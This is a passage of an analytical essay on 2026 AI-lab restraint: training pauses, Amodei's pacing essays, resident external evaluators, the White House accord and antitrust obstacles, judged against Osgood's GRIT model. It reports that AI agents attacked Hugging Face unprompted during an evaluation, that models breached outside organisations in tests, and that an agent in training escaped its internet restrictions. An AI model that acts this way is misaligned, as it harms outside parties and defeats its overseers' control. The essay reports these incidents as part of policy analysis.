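Withdrawing the commitment made later promises harder to believe. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders considered the commitment broken and that some no longer valued such promises at all. Kennedy's nuclear test pledge could have lapsed without his breaking his word, because he had stated its condition at the start.

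### Pauses after accidents

In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had then paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its largest planned run ten days later. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, having found that its own models had breached outside organisations during tests.

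OpenAI paused again in September, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Turkish Webtekno report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links this pause to a series of breaches. In one, an agent in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause was over.

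These pauses were probably the most expensive restraint of the year, but OpenAI stopped to repair a loss of control. A rival could learn from this only that OpenAI had a problem. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

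### Amodei's offer and the replies

The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that came closer to Osgood's model. He argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought a more capable swarm that behaved like the one in July could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

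Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and he called on governments to make other companies match it. He put evaluator access first because nobody could trust the later steps without a way to check them.

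Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to slow down and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

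On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge brought in Google and Meta, but an outside auditor may see far less than an employee does.

OpenAI had already tried something similar before the rapid exchange between Amodei and Altman, although the exchange looks like reciprocation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot from 21 July to 11 August in which two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to work with OpenAI's internal systems. Amodei's essay therefore did not give OpenAI the idea, just as Kennedy's speech did not start the hot line, but it did get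 Altman to make a public promise, with a standard attached, that outsiders could hold him to.

### What the evaluators received

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff had desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can ask for cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

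METR is the only group with employee-level access to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and that those in the lowest need its permission to publish. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a company like Anthropic, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

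OpenAI named four outside groups on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce, a research group, will stay for six weeks, and METR and the research company Goodfire have their own projects.

Some researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work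 exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord gave OpenAI a weaker promise to fulfil instead of Altman's. A broad agreement can undermine a unilateral exchange in this way because it sets a minimum that every company knows will be accepted.

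OpenAI had still conceded more than in the summer pilot. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from their public summary, whereas Apollo won the right to explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic delivered full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI's answer was therefore the same kind of step as Anthropic's, but it was smaller and came two months after the promise.

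### The second essay

Anthropic took larger steps in the autumn, which Amodei set out on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. Amodei still opposed a complete pause, mainly because he feared authoritarian states would get ahead.

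Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay freed staff for security work, and that those staff found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

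He called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were ahead, the delay would give up nearly half of a three-month lead, or less than a quarter of a six-month one.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days after training it. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wanted Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the voluntary period absurdly short. He assumed that once AI began improving itself, it would reach dangerous levels after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and the proposed law would add 360 to 540.

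Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and safeguards that companies would have to demonstrate before passing each new capability threshold. They did not announce a matching delay or waiting period, though they cited their September pause and the competitive disadvantage it caused, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). They also promised to keep publishing the company's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These figures give rivals some information about OpenAI's pace, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from tests on OpenAI's own code.

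Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### The moves compared with Osgood's rules

The table compares three of the year's moves by Osgood's main rules and by what each one cost.

| | Anthropic's resident evaluators | Anthropic's training delay | OpenAI's pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in advance | Yes, a month before they started | Partly, and to investors first | No |
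| Invitation | Explicit | Mainly a request to Congress | None with the pauses themselves |
| Costly | Moderately | Yes, if the lead is short | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Checkable | Yes, since METR can publish | Hardly | Hardly |
| Answered | By OpenAI, in part | Not in kind | Not clearly |
| Enlarged | Yes, with the delay and the 14-day rule | Too early to tell | No |

The only step that was reciprocated was the one that best followed Osgood's rules. It also required less sacrifice than the others, so the comparison cannot show whether its openness or the smaller sacrifice explains why it was reciprocated.

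Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* explains why the training delay convinced few sceptics. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that there probably was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned it in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's staff could in principle confirm such dates from inside the company, which would make one initiative a way to check the next.

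Having several competitors also weakens the exchange. Osgood's initiator could base its next step on one rival's response, but Anthropic received a partial answer from OpenAI, three words of support from Musk, disagreement from Zuckerberg and new models from Google. If Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down, Google would gain on both.

### Other reasons to hold back

The July attack explains much of what the companies did. It frightened both at once, as the missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's essay, so it cannot have been a reply to it. Altman also faced growing pressure from inside the industry, with an employees' letter in July and later a series of resignations and public warnings. Siddiqui mentions a more mundane motive. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan,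 and a pause in training would have freed some chips.

Political pressure is most relevant to the evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, in the week OpenAI named its four groups, California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. OpenAI connected the programme to the White House accord. A company that expects regulation may also volunteer for a mild version in the hope of shaping the rules. Freedom Bunker quotes this complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who thought rules aimed at the largest laboratories would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

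Amodei gives a commercial explanation for why safety practices spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says that rivals then become much more interested in it. If he is right, a rival can match a safety step to compete for the same engineers, without coming to trust Anthropic or think better of it. GRIT depends on that change in attitude. This mechanism probably works better for evaluators and published reports, which recruits can see, than for a delay that would leave a company with a worse product.

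Anthropic's share sale gives mixed evidence. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, so it had reason to look responsible. But it also included the delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus and warned that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors. The shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning of the essay, though a major index was adding them the same day, which forces some funds to buy. Investors did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster.

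### Competition law

AI companies that agree to slow development might break several laws, an obstacle Kennedy and Khrushchev did not face in agreeing to stop nuclear testing. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to limit output particularly severely. European Union law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

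A good motive may not protect an agreement among rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. Unlike the car makers' agreement, a pact to delay more capable AI would aim to prevent harm, but it would still be an agreement among rivals to hold back a technology. Informal White House support would not necessarily protect it either, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal official approval does not excuse an illegal agreement.

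A company that decides alone to delay a model faces much less antitrust risk than one that agrees with rivals to do so, because the Sherman Act's rule on agreements requires more than one party. Rivals may also match the delay if they decide to independently, since American law does not forbid parallel conduct by itself. The law therefore makes unilateral initiatives safer for companies than negotiated limits, which suits GRIT better than Etzioni's gradualism.

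A company that publicly invites a rival to reciprocate can run into antitrust law. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to set out the terms on which it would stop a price war with its only rival. The commission did not need to prove that the rival had agreed. An AI company that announced "we will delay our next model for as long as you delay yours" would be following Kennedy's example closely, and might face the same kind of case.

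Asking rivals to admit evaluators is less risky because it affects neither prices nor the supply of models. This may be one reason the companies' explicit invitations have been about inspection, while Amodei took his proposal for a speed limit to Congress. A law could bind Google and Meta as well as the companies already willing to wait, without requiring the companies to agree. It would not bind developers in China, who Amodei estimates are at most six to twelve months behind.
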